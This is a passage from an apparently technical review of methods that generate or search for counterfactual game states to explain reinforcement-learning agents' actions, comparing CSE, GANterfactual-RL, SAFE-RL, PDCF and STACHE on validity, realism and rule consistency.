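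Huber and colleagues started with 400,000 states per agent. They kept 230,450 for a Pacman agent trained on the normal rewards and 277,045 for one rewarded only for eating power pills, but only 40,580 for one rewarded for every step it survived. The survival agent lasted about 6,500 steps per game, compared with about 700 for the other two, and probably spent much of that time in the same few positions. It also had the lowest validity, 46%. The small dataset may be the reason, but this agent was also trained with a different algorithm.

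Huber and colleagues also trained a model without the preparation steps for the agent with normal rewards, and tested both models on the same clean test set. Without the preparation, validity fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and the share of unchanged pixel values fell from 73 to 50%, so the generated frames worked less often and differed more from the original. Because the steps were left out together, it's unclear which of them mattered. The test set is also balanced, giving rare actions as much weight as common ones, which puts a model trained on unbalanced data at a disadvantage. Even so, the model without the preparation had higher validity than CSE, which reached 0.28 for this agent.

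The preparation isn't essential in every game. For Space Invaders, Huber and colleagues skipped the balancing and most of the duplicate removal to stay closer to Olson and colleagues' set-up, and they still got their highest validity, 70%, with the normal agent.

### SAFE-RL and the saliency map

Samadi and colleagues thought that earlier generators often produced implausible frames because they had no information about where to make changes. Their method, SAFE-RL, gives the generator a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network. They make the map with Eigen-CAM, which takes the strongest pattern of activity in the agent's convolutional layers and projects it back onto the image. The map, m, gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. They call the agent a "grey box" because making the map requires the agent's weights.

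The generator receives the stack of four frames s, the map m and the target action a′. It returns a new stack s′ and a predicted saliency map m′ for it. Its design comes from AttentionGAN, which draws new content and also a mask, Att, that determines where the content goes:

s′ = Att ⊙ content + (1 − Att) ⊙ s

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where the mask is 0, the original pixels stay unchanged, so SAFE-RL can copy the background. CSE and GANterfactual-RL have to redraw the whole background and can damage it.

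The discriminator now judges only realism, and the agent itself takes over from D_cls through the loss −log π(a′|s′). The reconstruction loss stays, extended to cover the saliency map. Samadi and colleagues add two new losses:

L_fuse = average of ‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁
L_pred = average of ‖m′ − M(s′)‖₁

The fuse loss penalises changes outside the salient regions but doesn't forbid them. A change to a pixel with a saliency of 0.1 adds nine times as much to the loss as the same change to a pixel with a saliency of 0.9.

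The prediction loss compares the generator's predicted map with M(s′), the map that Eigen-CAM makes when the agent receives the new frames. Samadi and colleagues added it because of a fault in SAFE, their earlier method for image classifiers. SAFE's generator simply copied the map it had been given, using it both as its mask and as its prediction. A copy no longer suffices when the target is the agent's actual map for the altered frames. (The total loss printed in the paper omits the reconstruction loss, probably by mistake, since the experiments give it a weight of 10.)

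They tested the two new losses on a simulated highway, where a deep Q-learning agent drives as fast as it can without hitting other cars:

| Fuse loss | Prediction loss | Pixels changed | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 78% | 77% |
| off | on | 77% | 95% |
| on | off | 55% | 81% |
| on | on | 58% | 100% |

The fuse loss reduces the number of changed pixels, and the prediction loss accounts for most of the gain in validity.

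The row with both losses off is the most surprising, because that version already uses the agent's own output in training. In Samadi and colleagues' tests, GANterfactual-RL reached 74% validity for the same agent. Using the real agent instead of a classifier that imitates it, generating all four frames and using a better generator together raised validity by only about three points, so the classifier's errors were evidently not the main obstacle in the highway environment. Samadi and colleagues suggest that the prediction loss works by teaching the generator how the agent distributes its attention, which is a more detailed signal than one probability per stack. This is plausible, but the ablation covers only one agent in one environment.

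The complete method reached 94 to 100% validity in Pong but only 39 to 57% in Space Invaders and Ms Pacman, so including the agent in the loss doesn't guarantee valid counterfactuals. Without an ablation for those two games, it's hard to say whether the fuse loss prevented changes the agent would have needed to choose the target action.

In one highway query state, the agent chose to accelerate, and SAFE-RL generated a counterfactual state for each of the four other actions. To make the agent change to the left lane, SAFE-RL put cars in front and on the right. To make it change to the right lane, SAFE-RL put them in front and on the left. To make it slow down, SAFE-RL surrounded the agent's car, and to make it hold its speed, SAFE-RL closed the right lane. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the policy is rational. The first three frames support this, but the last adds little, because the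 car was already at top speed and the agent valued holding its speed and accelerating equally, so almost any change might have changed its choice.

### Can the map be trusted?

SAFE-RL relies on the saliency map to mark what matters to the agent. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) give reasons to doubt that such maps do this. They collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that researchers had based on saliency maps, and found that only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested some hypotheses of their own by altering the game state itself and comparing the maps before and after.

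In Amidar, a game similar to Pacman, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, such as holding it constant or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's reward changed, typically because it died early, but the score's saliency stayed much the same. The saliency of enemies was also almost unrelated to their distance from the player, even when the researchers moved the enemies themselves. They had expected nearby enemies to be more salient, since the agent has to avoid them. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses about an agent but can't explain its behaviour by themselves.

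This doesn't refute SAFE-RL. Atrey and colleagues tested three other kinds of map, and SAFE-RL uses its map to guide the changes, not as the explanation. If the agent chooses the target action when given the changed frames, the changes were enough to cause that choice, even if the map is poor.

If the agent depends on something that the map misses, the fuse loss steers the generator away from changing it, and the viewer never learns of the dependence. Samadi and colleagues criticise CSE for changing the score in a Pong frame from 7–0 to 7–1, which they call unrelated to the action. They may well be right, but the Amidar agent did depend on the score, and a method that discourages changes to the score would not reveal such a dependence in Pong.

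Eigen-CAM has two further drawbacks for this purpose. It summarises the network's activity without reference to any action, so it gives the same map for every target action. It also describes the query state, where the most useful change may be to add a car to an empty stretch of road. The method can add cars, as the highway examples show, but the fuse loss is low only for additions where the map is already bright. The small number of changed pixels therefore shows that the fuse loss worked, but is not evidence that the map was right.

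Editing an object and running the agent again directly tests whether that object affects the agent's action. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) does this for Super Mario Bros. Removing an enemy and the top of a pipe changed the agent's action from an accelerated jump to the right to a plain jump, while removing the ground behind Mario in another scene did not change its action. The same test would work for SAFE-RL if it included a few objects that the saliency map does not highlight.

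### Access, speed and choice of action

| | CSE | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the agent | Its internal vector and action layer | Recorded states and actions | Its weights, for the maps and the loss |
| Agent judges generated frames in training | No | No | Yes |
| Work for each explanation | A gradient search, then one drawing | One pass through the generator | One saliency map and one pass |
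| User can choose the target action | Yes | Yes | Yes |

GANterfactual-RL is the only one of the three methods that works with just recordings of an agent. A developer with full access gains most from SAFE-RL, at least in settings like the highway. All three require training a new generator for each agent, which is inconvenient for a developer who retrains the agent every day.

In Huber and colleagues' tests, GANterfactual-RL took about 0.01 seconds per frame. CSE took between 0.02 and 6.2 seconds on average, depending on the agent, because the length of its gradient search varies. Six seconds would be tolerable for a person studying a replay, but too slow for explaining thousands of frames. SAFE-RL should be nearly as fast as GANterfactual-RL, since it only adds the saliency map, but Samadi and colleagues didn't measure speed.

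GANterfactual-RL and SAFE-RL give the target action to the generator as an input, and train the generator on all the alternative actions. CSE uses the target action only to guide its search for action probabilities. Because the generators in GANterfactual-RL and SAFE-RL receive only the name of an action, these two methods don't distinguish between an agent that barely prefers that action and one that is certain of it.

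### Diffusion models and other newer generators

Diffusion models have replaced GANs for most image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. To edit an existing image, one adds some noise to it and steers the noise removal towards the desired result.

Diffusion models have hardly been used to generate counterfactual game states. None of the five counterfactual-state methods in Saulières' survey uses one. The closest methods explain image classifiers. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes one that, like SAFE-RL, restricts changes to a chosen region. At every denoising step, it takes the area inside a mask from the image being steered towards the new class and the area outside from the original background. This is stricter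 than the fuse loss, which only penalizes changes outside the region, so an inaccurate map would harm the results more.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a diffusion model to edit a driving system's front camera image. A detector lists the objects in the image, a vision-language model proposes an edit, and the diffusion model makes it. The researchers then rerun the planner with all other inputs fixed and record what changes inside it and in its output. They start with an edit and observe the response, whereas generating a counterfactual state starts with the desired response. Trying many edits until the action changes could turn their method into a search. The method also benefits from image editors that can already depict streets, and no such editor is likely to exist for the maze of Ms Pacman.

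Other recent work generates altered states for purposes other than explaining RL agents. *Look Back* (2026) uses a diffusion model of the Chrome dinosaur game to generate training frames showing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and the game's chance events had stayed the same. A counterfactual state instead shows circumstances in which the agent would have chosen the other action. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion to attack agents by altering the images they see. *Reward-Preserving Counterfactual State Editing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes small edits to recorded observations that leave the predicted reward unchanged, to make agents trained on those recordings more robust.

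*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to offering a new generator for explanations, though it uses world models rather than diffusion. It starts from DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model, which is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then adds a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the next one. The reverse model trains on the agent's recorded experience played backwards, with each image paired with the action that led to it. When a user names the action they had expected, the forward model predicts where it would have led, and the reverse model works back to the state that should have come before, which is shown as the explanation.

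A study with 70 participants tested the method in a version of Crafter where the agent makes coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. The researchers deliberately trained the agent in fixed worlds, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agent failed. The generated picture showed the surroundings the agent would have needed to succeed, such as the missing object in its usual place.

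The method suits this set-up particularly well. The reverse model learns which states came before an action in the agent's experience, and the agent chose that action in most of them. But training does not run the policy on the states the model generates, or reward the model for staying close to the query state. This matters little in a fixed kitchen, where the stove has only one usual place. If a game's layout keeps changing, though, many earlier states could fit the same action, and nothing would make the model generate the one closest to the query state.

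## Do generated frames look like the game and obey its rules?

A generated frame can make the agent choose the target action and still show something that never happens in the game. Researchers call such frames unrealistic, implausible or unfaithful, but these words cover four separate demands:

1. Visual realism: the picture looks as if the game had drawn it.
2. Rule consistency: the game's rules allow what the picture shows.
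3. Reachability: play can lead there from the query state.
4. Policy likelihood: this agent's own play is likely to lead there.

Suppose that in Pong the agent leads 5–0 and the ball is on its way to the agent's paddle. A frame with a second, sharply drawn paddle on the agent's side can look like Pong, but it breaks the rules because each player has only one paddle. If the only change is that the score reads 4–0, the frame shows a legal moment of Pong, but play can't get there from 5–0 because scores never go down. A score of 5–3 is reachable if the agent misses three balls, but an agent that hardly ever misses is unlikely to get there through its own play. A frame can also obey the rules without looking like the game, for example when the ball is a grey smear in a legal place.

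Papers are hard to compare because they use terms differently. Olson and colleagues use "fidelity" for visual realism, while Gajcin and colleagues use it for policy likelihood. Samadi and colleagues (2023) call a state plausible if it is "legitimate and actionable", which combines rule consistency with something close to reachability. Anyone who knows the game can judge visual realism and rule consistency from the altered state alone, but reachability and policy likelihood also depend on the query state.

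### How real do the frames look?

Olson and colleagues tested how realistic the generated frames looked to 30 people who were not experts in machine learning, about half of them undergraduates. Each participant played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 images in random order, from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"). Ten images came from the game, ten from CSE, and ten from the ablated version that generates frames from the agent's internal vector alone. The mean ratings were 1.93 for the ablated version, 4.00 for CSE, and 4.97 for the real frames.

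The real frames scored about 5, one point below the maximum, probably because people told to look for fakes start to doubt real frames too. That makes about 5 the realistic ceiling for generated frames. CSE's mean score was roughly two thirds of the way from the ablated version's score to that of the real frames, and it corresponds to the label "more than half real".

Olson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the CSE frames and the real frames (p = 0.458). They used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks paired differences by size and checks whether they lean one way. The p-value means that if there were no true difference, a result leaning at least this far would occur about 46% of the time. A small or noisy study can easily produce such a result even when the difference is real, so the test doesn't show that the frames look equally real. Showing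 that would require choosing a margin in advance, such as half a point, and testing whether the difference lies within it. The observed gap of 0.97 is outside that margin.

The p-value is also odd. A value so close to 0.5 means the ranked differences almost balanced out, which is hard to reconcile with an average gap of nearly a point. A very uneven spread of ratings might explain it, but Olson and colleagues report only the means. Their summary, that the frames were close to looking faithful but not perfect, is a reasonable description of a mean rating of 4.00.

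The ratings also don't capture some faults. Participants judged each image without its query state, so a frame that was missing a shot would have looked normal. A generator that produced the same convincing picture for every query state could have scored very well. Because the participants knew the game, a low rating might reflect either blur or an object that shouldn't be there, and these problems have different causes.

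### Extra submarines, missing shots and cars off the road

Individual frames show more about what goes wrong. Olson and colleagues published some of their own failures, and Samadi and colleagues found others when they ran CSE and GANterfactual-RL on their own agents. Samadi and colleagues chose their examples to highlight the advantages of a competing method, so the examples show that these faults occur but not how often.

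| Fault | Method and environment | Breaks a rule? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two submarines for one player | CSE, Seaquest | Yes | The loss doesn't count objects |
| Two paddles for one player | CSE, Pong | Yes | The same |
| Score changes from 7–0 to 7–1 | CSE, Pong | No | The generator redraws the whole frame |
| Shots vanish | CSE, Space Invaders | No | Small objects add little to the loss |
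| Vehicles leave the road | GANterfactual-RL, highway and roundabout | Yes | No loss term states where vehicles may be |

None of the generator's training frames contained two submarines. Olson and colleagues explain that, given the counterfactual inputs, its best prediction was to put a submarine in both places. The squared-error loss helps explain why. Suppose the inputs leave two positions equally likely, and a submarine covers n pixels of brightness 1 on a black background. If the generator draws one submarine, its error is 0 half the time and 2n the other half (n pixels missing and n pixels too many), for an average of n. If it draws both, one is always wrong, so the error is again n, no worse than drawing one. If it draws both at half brightness, all 2n pixels are off by 0.5, and the error falls to 2n × 0.25 = 0.5n.

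The code can conflict with the new action probabilities in this way if it still contains some information about the original action. This probably also explains the second paddle in Pong. Two of Olson and colleagues' ablations support this general account. In both, the generator received the agent's internal vector z. It reconstructed real frames accurately, which surprised the researchers, but the frames it generated from altered vectors were quite unrealistic. The generator could evidently draw Space Invaders well enough, but failed when its inputs were unlike those it was trained on.

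GANterfactual-RL can place cars off the road even though its discriminator penalises unrealistic frames. In one highway example from Samadi and colleagues, the counterfactual was meant to change the agent's action from holding its speed to moving right, and the generator moved another vehicle off the road to the left. In the roundabout, it also faded out vehicles irrelevant to the decision and drew one that didn't look like a vehicle from the simulator. The discriminator learns about roads only from recorded frames, and its score is one of several terms in the generator's loss. If putting a car on the verge greatly increases the action classifier's confidence in the target action, it may lower the generator's total loss even though the frame is less realistic.

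In 2023, Samadi and colleagues argued more broadly that a GAN can't guarantee plausible images because it synthesises a new picture instead of moving the objects in the original. This applies equally to SAFE-RL, the GAN they published a year later. Its loss has no term requiring cars to stay on roads. Cars do stay on roads in the paper's examples, which is encouraging, but a few chosen examples are weak evidence for a rule that should always hold.

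The changed score and the vanishing shots are harder to catch because the resulting frames break no rule. A Pong score can be 7–1, and Space Invaders often has no shots in the air. These faults can be seen only by comparing the frame with the query state, so a rule checker would miss them. It could catch the second paddle, but only with a program that reliably counts paddles in an image. Such checks are much easier when the state is a list of numbers, as in the bike-sharing network.

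### One frame or four?

An Atari agent receives a stack of four frames, so a single frame can look flawless and still be part of an impossible input. Huber and colleagues save only the newest frame of each stack because they want explanations to look like what people see during play, in colour and at full size. They also argue that the newest frame generally influences the agent's decision most. To test a generated frame on the agent, they fill the stack with copies of it. SAFE-RL instead generates all four frames, plus a colour version of the newest one for people to look at.

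Pong shows what this does to a moving object. Say the ball moves 4 pixels to the right and 2 pixels down per frame, and is now 24 pixels from the agent's paddle. Its height, counted in pixels from the top of the screen, was 30, 32 and 34 in the older frames and is 36 now. It will reach the paddle's side in six frames, at a height of 36 + 6 × 2 = 48. The paddle is at 42, so a sensible agent moves down. To make the agent move up, a generator might put the ball at 24 in the newest frame. The stack could then look like any of these:

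| Stack | Ball's height, oldest to newest | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| Query state | 30, 32, 34, 36 | Falls, arrives at 48 |
| One new frame, copied four times | 24, 24, 24, 24 | None |
| One new frame after three old ones | 30, 32, 34, 24 | Falls, then leaps up 10 pixels |
| Four new frames, ball moved | 18, 20, 22, 24 | Falls, arrives at 36 |
| Four new frames, direction changed | 42, 40, 38, 36 | Rises, arrives at 24 |

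Copying one frame to fill the stack stops the ball in mid-air, so the agent can no longer tell whether the ball is approaching or where it will arrive. During a rally the ball always moves, so every such stack breaks a rule of Pong, however good the picture is. If the agent moves up, it may be because the ball is above the paddle, or because the network does something arbitrary when nothing moves. Keeping the three old frames and replacing only the newest is no better, because the ball then makes a jump that never happens in the game.

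A method that generates all four frames can avoid this by moving the ball the same distance in each, but it has to learn to do so. Samadi and colleagues require the four frames to be consistent with each other, so that vehicles, for example, make realistic manoeuvres and keep to speed limits. SAFE-RL has no separate loss for motion, but its discriminator takes the whole stack of frames as input and can therefore learn to reject a ball that jumps, which GANterfactual-RL's single-frame discriminator can't do.

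In the last row of the table, only the direction of the ball has changed, so the newest frame of the counterfactual state is identical to that of the query state. A person who compares these two frames will see no difference, although the agent has a good reason to act differently. Samadi and colleagues solve this in their Pong examples by drawing arrows along the ball's path. In Olson and colleagues' second study, participants could click on the query state to play its last few frames as an animation, but the counterfactual state was a still picture.

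It is less clear how much copying hurts in practice. In Samadi and colleagues' Pong tests, GANterfactual-RL still produced the target action in 66 to 85% of cases, compared with at least 94% for SAFE-RL. Perhaps these agents rely mostly on where objects are. But someone watching the agent play would want to know how it acts when the ball is moving, and a high success rate with a motionless ball doesn't show that.

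### Does it matter if a frame is impossible?

The objection to impossible frames is that they test the network outside the conditions it was trained for. If a frame shows two submarines, the network still outputs an action, but an explanation based on that action may describe a quirk that never affects a real game.

Olson and colleagues reply that perfect fidelity may not be necessary. Their generated frames had blurred areas and sometimes lacked shots, yet 27 of 30 participants who studied them could tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one that couldn't see its own cannon. Of another 30 participants, who were given real frames from earlier play, only 14 picked the right agent. On this view, frames need to be realistic enough for the task, and beyond that other qualities matter more.

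This is good evidence that imperfect frames can be useful, but it doesn't show how much realism is enough. In the frames for the flawed agent, the cannon never moved, which people can notice even in a slightly blurry image. If the flaw had been blindness to shots, a generator that sometimes loses shots by accident could have misled them.

The real frames used for comparison were often far from the query state, so the comparison doesn't show that realism is unimportant. Some showed a game that had just restarted, or one with many enemies added or removed. In some, the flawed agent's cannon had also moved, which hid the flaw participants were looking for. The comparison suggests that an imperfect frame close to the query state can work better than a real one far from it. A real frame close to the query state might have worked better than either.

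How far the objection applies also depends on the method. GANterfactual-RL and SAFE-RL are meant to produce frames on which the agent acts differently, so an impossible frame puts the agent in unfamiliar conditions. CSE never runs the agent on the finished frame, so an impossible detail such as a second submarine reveals little about the agent. Realism matters for CSE mainly because people take the picture as evidence.

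Artefacts can bother viewers even when they don't mislead them. In Huber and colleagues' study with Pacman agents, some participants who received frames from CSE or GANterfactual-RL complained of too many artefacts. One of them found the frames somewhat helpful but thought they would have worked better without the artefacts.

### Redrawing the frame without changing the action

A simple control for measuring how much these faults affect the agent would be to have the generator redraw the query state without asking for a different action, then check whether the agent still makes its original choice. If the choice changes, redrawing alone can change it, so a counterfactual frame from the same generator can't be trusted to show why the agent acted as it did.

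For GANterfactual-RL, the control should also separate the effect of redrawing from that of copying. One would run the agent on four inputs in turn:

1. The real stack.
2. The newest real frame, copied four times.
3. The same frame redrawn for the original action, copied four times.
4. The counterfactual frame, copied four times.

A change in the agent's choice between the first and second inputs comes from the loss of motion, and a change between the second and third comes from the redrawing. Only a change between the third and fourth comes from the requested edit. Validity is usually measured on the fourth input alone, so a frame can count as a success even when the copying or the blur changed the agent's choice.

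CSE can redraw a frame from its code and its original action probabilities. Because it draws one frame at a time, one could redraw each of the four recorded frames separately and keep the motion. This is harder with SAFE-RL, because its generator trains only on requests for a different action. One could instead translate the stack to another action and back, as the reconstruction loss does in training, and run the agent on the result.

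Olson and colleagues ran a similar check on one part of CSE, the Wasserstein autoencoder. They passed the agent's internal vector through it, let the agent act on the decoded vector, and found that the agent consistently achieved the same average score. This is reassuring about the autoencoder, but it doesn't test the generator's pictures, and an agent can change many individual actions without changing its average score. *Look Back* evaluates its altered dinosaur-game frames for "composition", among other criteria. In research on counterfactual images, this usually means that an edit which changes nothing should return the original picture. The control proposed here applies the same idea to the agent's choice, which can change even when the picture looks the same to a person.

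A generator that passes the control may still produce bad counterfactual frames. The two ablations that reconstructed real frames accurately might well have passed it, yet their counterfactual frames were unrealistic. So the control can rule out a generator, but someone still has to inspect the counterfactual frames for errors such as a second submarine.

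## How can counterfactual states be found by searching recorded or editable states?

Researchers can find a counterfactual state by searching recordings of earlier play, or by moving objects in the game and letting the game draw the result. Because the game itself draws every state, neither method produces errors such as a half-erased car or a second submarine. The main difficulty is the number of states to search through.

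### Looking up a recorded state

Olson and colleagues used nearest-neighbour retrieval as the baseline for CSE in their second user study. They had a Space Invaders agent play for 25 million steps with some random actions, as they did when recording CSE's training data. At each step they stored the state, the agent's internal vector z (a list of 256 numbers), and the action. To explain an action in a new game, they took the stored states with a different action, found the one whose z was closest to the query state's by Euclidean distance, and showed its frame.

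The same search works for a single target action, but then there are fewer states to choose from. Olson and colleagues accepted any action other than the original one, which made finding a close match as likely as possible.

A retrieved state comes with four real frames, so its objects move as they do in the game. It is also certain to be valid if the log records the agent's own choices. However, Olson and colleagues describe storing the action taken, which could have been random. The search might then return a state almost identical to the query state, in which the agent would still have preferred the original action. Running the action layer on each stored vector would prevent this by giving the agent's real preference, and it takes little computation.

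Even a log of 25 million steps often contained nothing close to the query state, because the game has so many possible states. The aliens start in six columns of six, and a shot hits the lowest alien in a column first, so each column can have zero to six aliens left. That gives 7⁶ = 117,649 formations. With roughly a hundred positions for the cannon, there are about 12 million combinations, nearly half the number of steps in the log, before counting the shots, the damage to the barriers and the position of the whole formation.

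As the log grows, the nearest recorded state gets closer only slowly. If states vary in ten independent ways, halving the typical distance to the nearest one takes about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many states. Storage and search time grow in proportion to the log's length, and the vectors alone already take up about 26 gigabytes. A longer log also doesn't help retrieval find situations that the agent's policy never reaches.

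Measuring distance in the agent's own vector caused another problem. One of the two agents couldn't see its cannon, so its vector contained hardly any information about where the cannon was. Two states with the cannon at opposite ends of the screen could count as neighbours, which probably explains why the cannon moved in some frames retrieved for that agent. A distance that also compared object positions would have favoured frames with the cannon in the same place and removed the need for access to the agent's internal vector.

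### Searching a list of objects with gradients

Samadi and colleagues avoided the limits of a log in 2023 with a method they call PDCF, which changes the objects in a scene directly. Their agents receive images, but the simulators can also describe each scene as a short list of numbers. For driving, the list has 24 numbers, which give the positions and velocities of the vehicles. For Pong it has 16, presumably one coordinate for each paddle and two for the ball in each of the four frames. PDCF works in four steps:

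1. Train the agent, called the teacher, on images.
2. Train a small network, the student, to imitate the teacher's outputs from the object list alone. This is policy distillation.
3. Search for a nearby object list on which the student chooses the target action, using gradient descent and Wachter and colleagues' formula.
4. Draw that list as images and run the teacher on them.

If s and σ are the query state as images and as a list, and s′ and σ′ are the candidate in the same two forms, the candidate counts as valid when

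teacher(s) ≠ teacher(s′) = student(σ′).

The teacher has to switch to the same action as the student. This check matters because the search in step 3 follows the student's gradients, and the student may have learned something different from the teacher.

Samadi and colleagues judged the imitation by comparing scores. On the highway, students earned 92 to 102% of their teachers' rewards. In Pong, the student of the deep Q-learning agent reached 29, 52 or 109% of its teacher's score, depending on the loss function used to train it. A perfect imitation would score 100%. The student that reached 109% won by an average of 21 points, the maximum, and its teacher by 19.26, so the two must act differently in some states. Counting how often they choose the same action would be a better test.

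The next table gives the range of results across three agents in each environment, along with Samadi and colleagues' results for the two earlier generators.

| | Highway | Roundabout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, PDCF | 87–97% | 61–87% | 76–92% |
| Validity, CSE | 81–100% | Did not converge | 71–96% |
| Validity, GANterfactual-RL | 74–78% | 28–82% | 66–85% |
| Pixels changed, PDCF | 1.5–1.9% | 0.35–0.51% | 0.11–0.15% |
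| Pixels changed, CSE | 89–99% | Did not converge | 92–96% |
| Pixels changed, GANterfactual-RL | 59–80% | 100% | 57–82% |

PDCF changes far fewer pixels because the simulator redraws the background unchanged. Its advantage in validity is less consistent, since CSE had higher validity for three of the six agents on which CSE converged. Some of PDCF's failures may come from stopping the search too early. With the weight λ at 0.1, only 22% of candidates were valid for one highway agent, compared with 97% at 0.99, the highest weight tested. A higher weight might have made some of the invalid candidates valid, but with larger changes.

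Samadi and colleagues also write that PDCF did best on three automatic measures of image quality. Their results support this for only one, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. PDCF came first on that measure for all nine pairings of agent and environment. It came first for three pairings on one of the other measures and for none on the third.

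### Does PDCF guarantee plausible states?

Samadi and colleagues call PDCF the first method that guarantees plausibility. The guarantee largely holds for how objects look, because a simulator that draws one paddle for each entry in its list won't add an extra one, and cars will be car-shaped.

An edited state can break the game's rules. The search looks for a state that changes the agent's action and is a short distance from the original, and an object list with a car halfway off the road or two overlapping cars can meet both conditions. In Pong, the distance term even favours impossible motion. Moving the ball by 10 pixels in only the newest frame makes it jump but gives a distance of 10, while moving it by 10 pixels in all four frames gives a distance of √(4 × 10²) = 20.

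The published examples look sensible, but Samadi and colleagues don't report how often their states break a rule, so the guarantee is supported only by an argument and a few pictures. The guarantee would be much stronger if the search kept each car within the lanes, forbade overlaps, and described the ball by one position and one velocity, from which the simulator could compute all four frames.

PDCF needs a simulator that provides both images and object lists and can draw an edited list. It doesn't need the agent's weights, since step 4 only runs the agent. Each new agent needs a new student, but after that, searching over 16 or 24 numbers takes little compute. The search can only change what is in the object list. If a Pong agent reacts to the displayed score, which isn't in the list, the student can't learn this and PDCF will never change the score. The state it returns may also be further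 from the query state than necessary, because the search relies on the student's actions, and a smaller edit might have been enough to change the teacher's action.

An object list makes it possible to summarise many counterfactuals in familiar quantities. For one highway agent, Samadi and colleagues converted them into times to collision with the cars on the left, ahead and on the right, and fitted a decision tree. One of the resulting rules is that the agent moves right when these times are below 7.34, 5.96 and 9.64. Another is that it moves left when they are below 10.48, 4.23 and 3.5. Both rules apply when the times are 5, 4 and 3, so they can't both be correct as stated. Samadi and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are a considerable simplification.

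### Exact search in small worlds

When a state has only a few features with a few possible values each, one can try the edits in order of size and needs neither gradients nor a student. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, do this for agents in gridworlds. They divide the features into numerical ones, such as a row number, and categorical ones, such as a colour. The distance between two states is

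d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| over the numerical features + the number of categorical features that differ.

Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. A minimal counterfactual is a state in which the agent chooses a different action, at the smallest possible distance from the query state. There may be several. Elashkin and Grumberg also compute a robustness region, which contains every state reachable from the query state by moving from neighbour to neighbour without the agent's action changing.

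The algorithm is a breadth-first search, which checks all the states at distance 1, then all those at distance 2, and so on:

1. Put the query state in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue and run the agent on it.
3. If the action is the same as in the query state, add the state to the robustness region and put its unvisited neighbours in the queue.
4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and don't expand it.
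5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

A shorter version of the search stops once it has checked every state at the distance of the nearest counterfactual. It finds all the minimal counterfactuals but only part of the region.

A small invented example shows the search at work. An agent and a ghost stand in a row of six cells, with a pill in cell 6. A state has three features: the agent's cell, the ghost's cell, and whether the ghost is awake. In the query state (2, 5, awake), the agent moves right. Its policy, which the search doesn't use, is to move left if an awake ghost is in the same cell or the next one, and right otherwise. There are five edits of size 1:

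| Edited state | Action |
|---|---|
| (1, 5, awake) | right |
| (3, 5, awake) | right |
| (2, 4, awake) | right |
| (2, 6, awake) | right |
| (2, 5, asleep) | right |

None of them changes the action, so the search goes on to size 2. These edits either move one object by two cells or change two features by one step each:

| Edited state | Action |
|---|---|
| (4, 5, awake) | **left** |
| (2, 3, awake) | **left** |
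| (3, 4, awake) | **left** |
| (1, 4, awake) | right |
| (1, 6, awake) | right |
| (3, 6, awake) | right |
| (1, 5, asleep) | right |
| (3, 5, asleep) | right |
| (2, 4, asleep) | right |
| (2, 6, asleep) | right |

After running the agent on 16 of the 72 possible states, the search has found three minimal counterfactuals. Together they show that the agent's choice depends on the gap between it and the ghost, whereas (4, 5, awake) alone could suggest that the agent turns back at cell 4. Only the robustness region shows that a sleeping ghost is harmless, because it contains (4, 5, asleep), where the agent still moves right. Neither the counterfactuals nor the region can show whether the pill matters, because its position isn't one of the features.

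### What STACHE found

Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE on Taxi-v3, a 5-by-5 grid where a taxi collects a passenger from one of four landmarks and drives to another. The features are the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location (a landmark or the taxi) and the destination, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. They compared a deep Q-learning agent before training, halfway through training and at the end.

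In one query state, the taxi is at the same landmark as the passenger. The untrained agent drives into a wall, and its robustness region has nine states with no obvious pattern. Both trained versions pick up the passenger, and their region has three states, which differ only in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger makes the trained versions drive instead. This is good evidence that the agent has learned when to pick up the passenger.

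The one destination outside the region is the landmark where the passenger is already standing. Switching to it takes a single edit, so the resulting state must be a minimal counterfactual, but the ride would be over in that state and the agent would never have to act there. Another 96 of the 500 states can't occur in play. Elashkin and Grumberg describe their edited states as hypothetical and say the agent may never be able to reach them.

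In another query state, the taxi still has to drive to the passenger. The half-trained agent heads the wrong way, and its region contains only the query state. The fully trained agent heads south, and its region has 125 states, a quarter of the total. Yet moving the taxi by a single cell makes this agent go west, so a large region doesn't mean that the nearest counterfactual is far away.

Elashkin and Grumberg interpret a small region as precision when the agent picks up a passenger, but as brittleness in MiniGrid, where an agent has to cross an empty room to reach a goal. One decision to move forward in MiniGrid had a region of only two states, compared with 16 for another. Both interpretations may be right, but judging them requires knowledge of the task. For example, if turning is the best move from the neighbouring cell, a good agent should change its action there.

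STACHE only needs to run the agent, and its answers are exact for the chosen features. The number of states it must check depends on how many features there are and how far away the nearest counterfactual is. With k numerical features and no limits on their values, there are 2k states at distance 1 and 2k² at distance 2. For 100 features, there are 200 states at distance 1, 20,000 at distance 2 and about 1.3 million at distance 3. If each of the 28,224 numbers in an Atari frame stack were a feature, there would be about 1.6 billion states at distance 2, nearly all of them meaningless.

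The search also looks for any change in the agent's action rather than a particular one. It doesn't expand states in which the agent acts differently, so it can miss the nearest state with a particular action if states with other actions lie in between. Continuing through those states would fix this but require checking more states.

### Editing objects through the game's code

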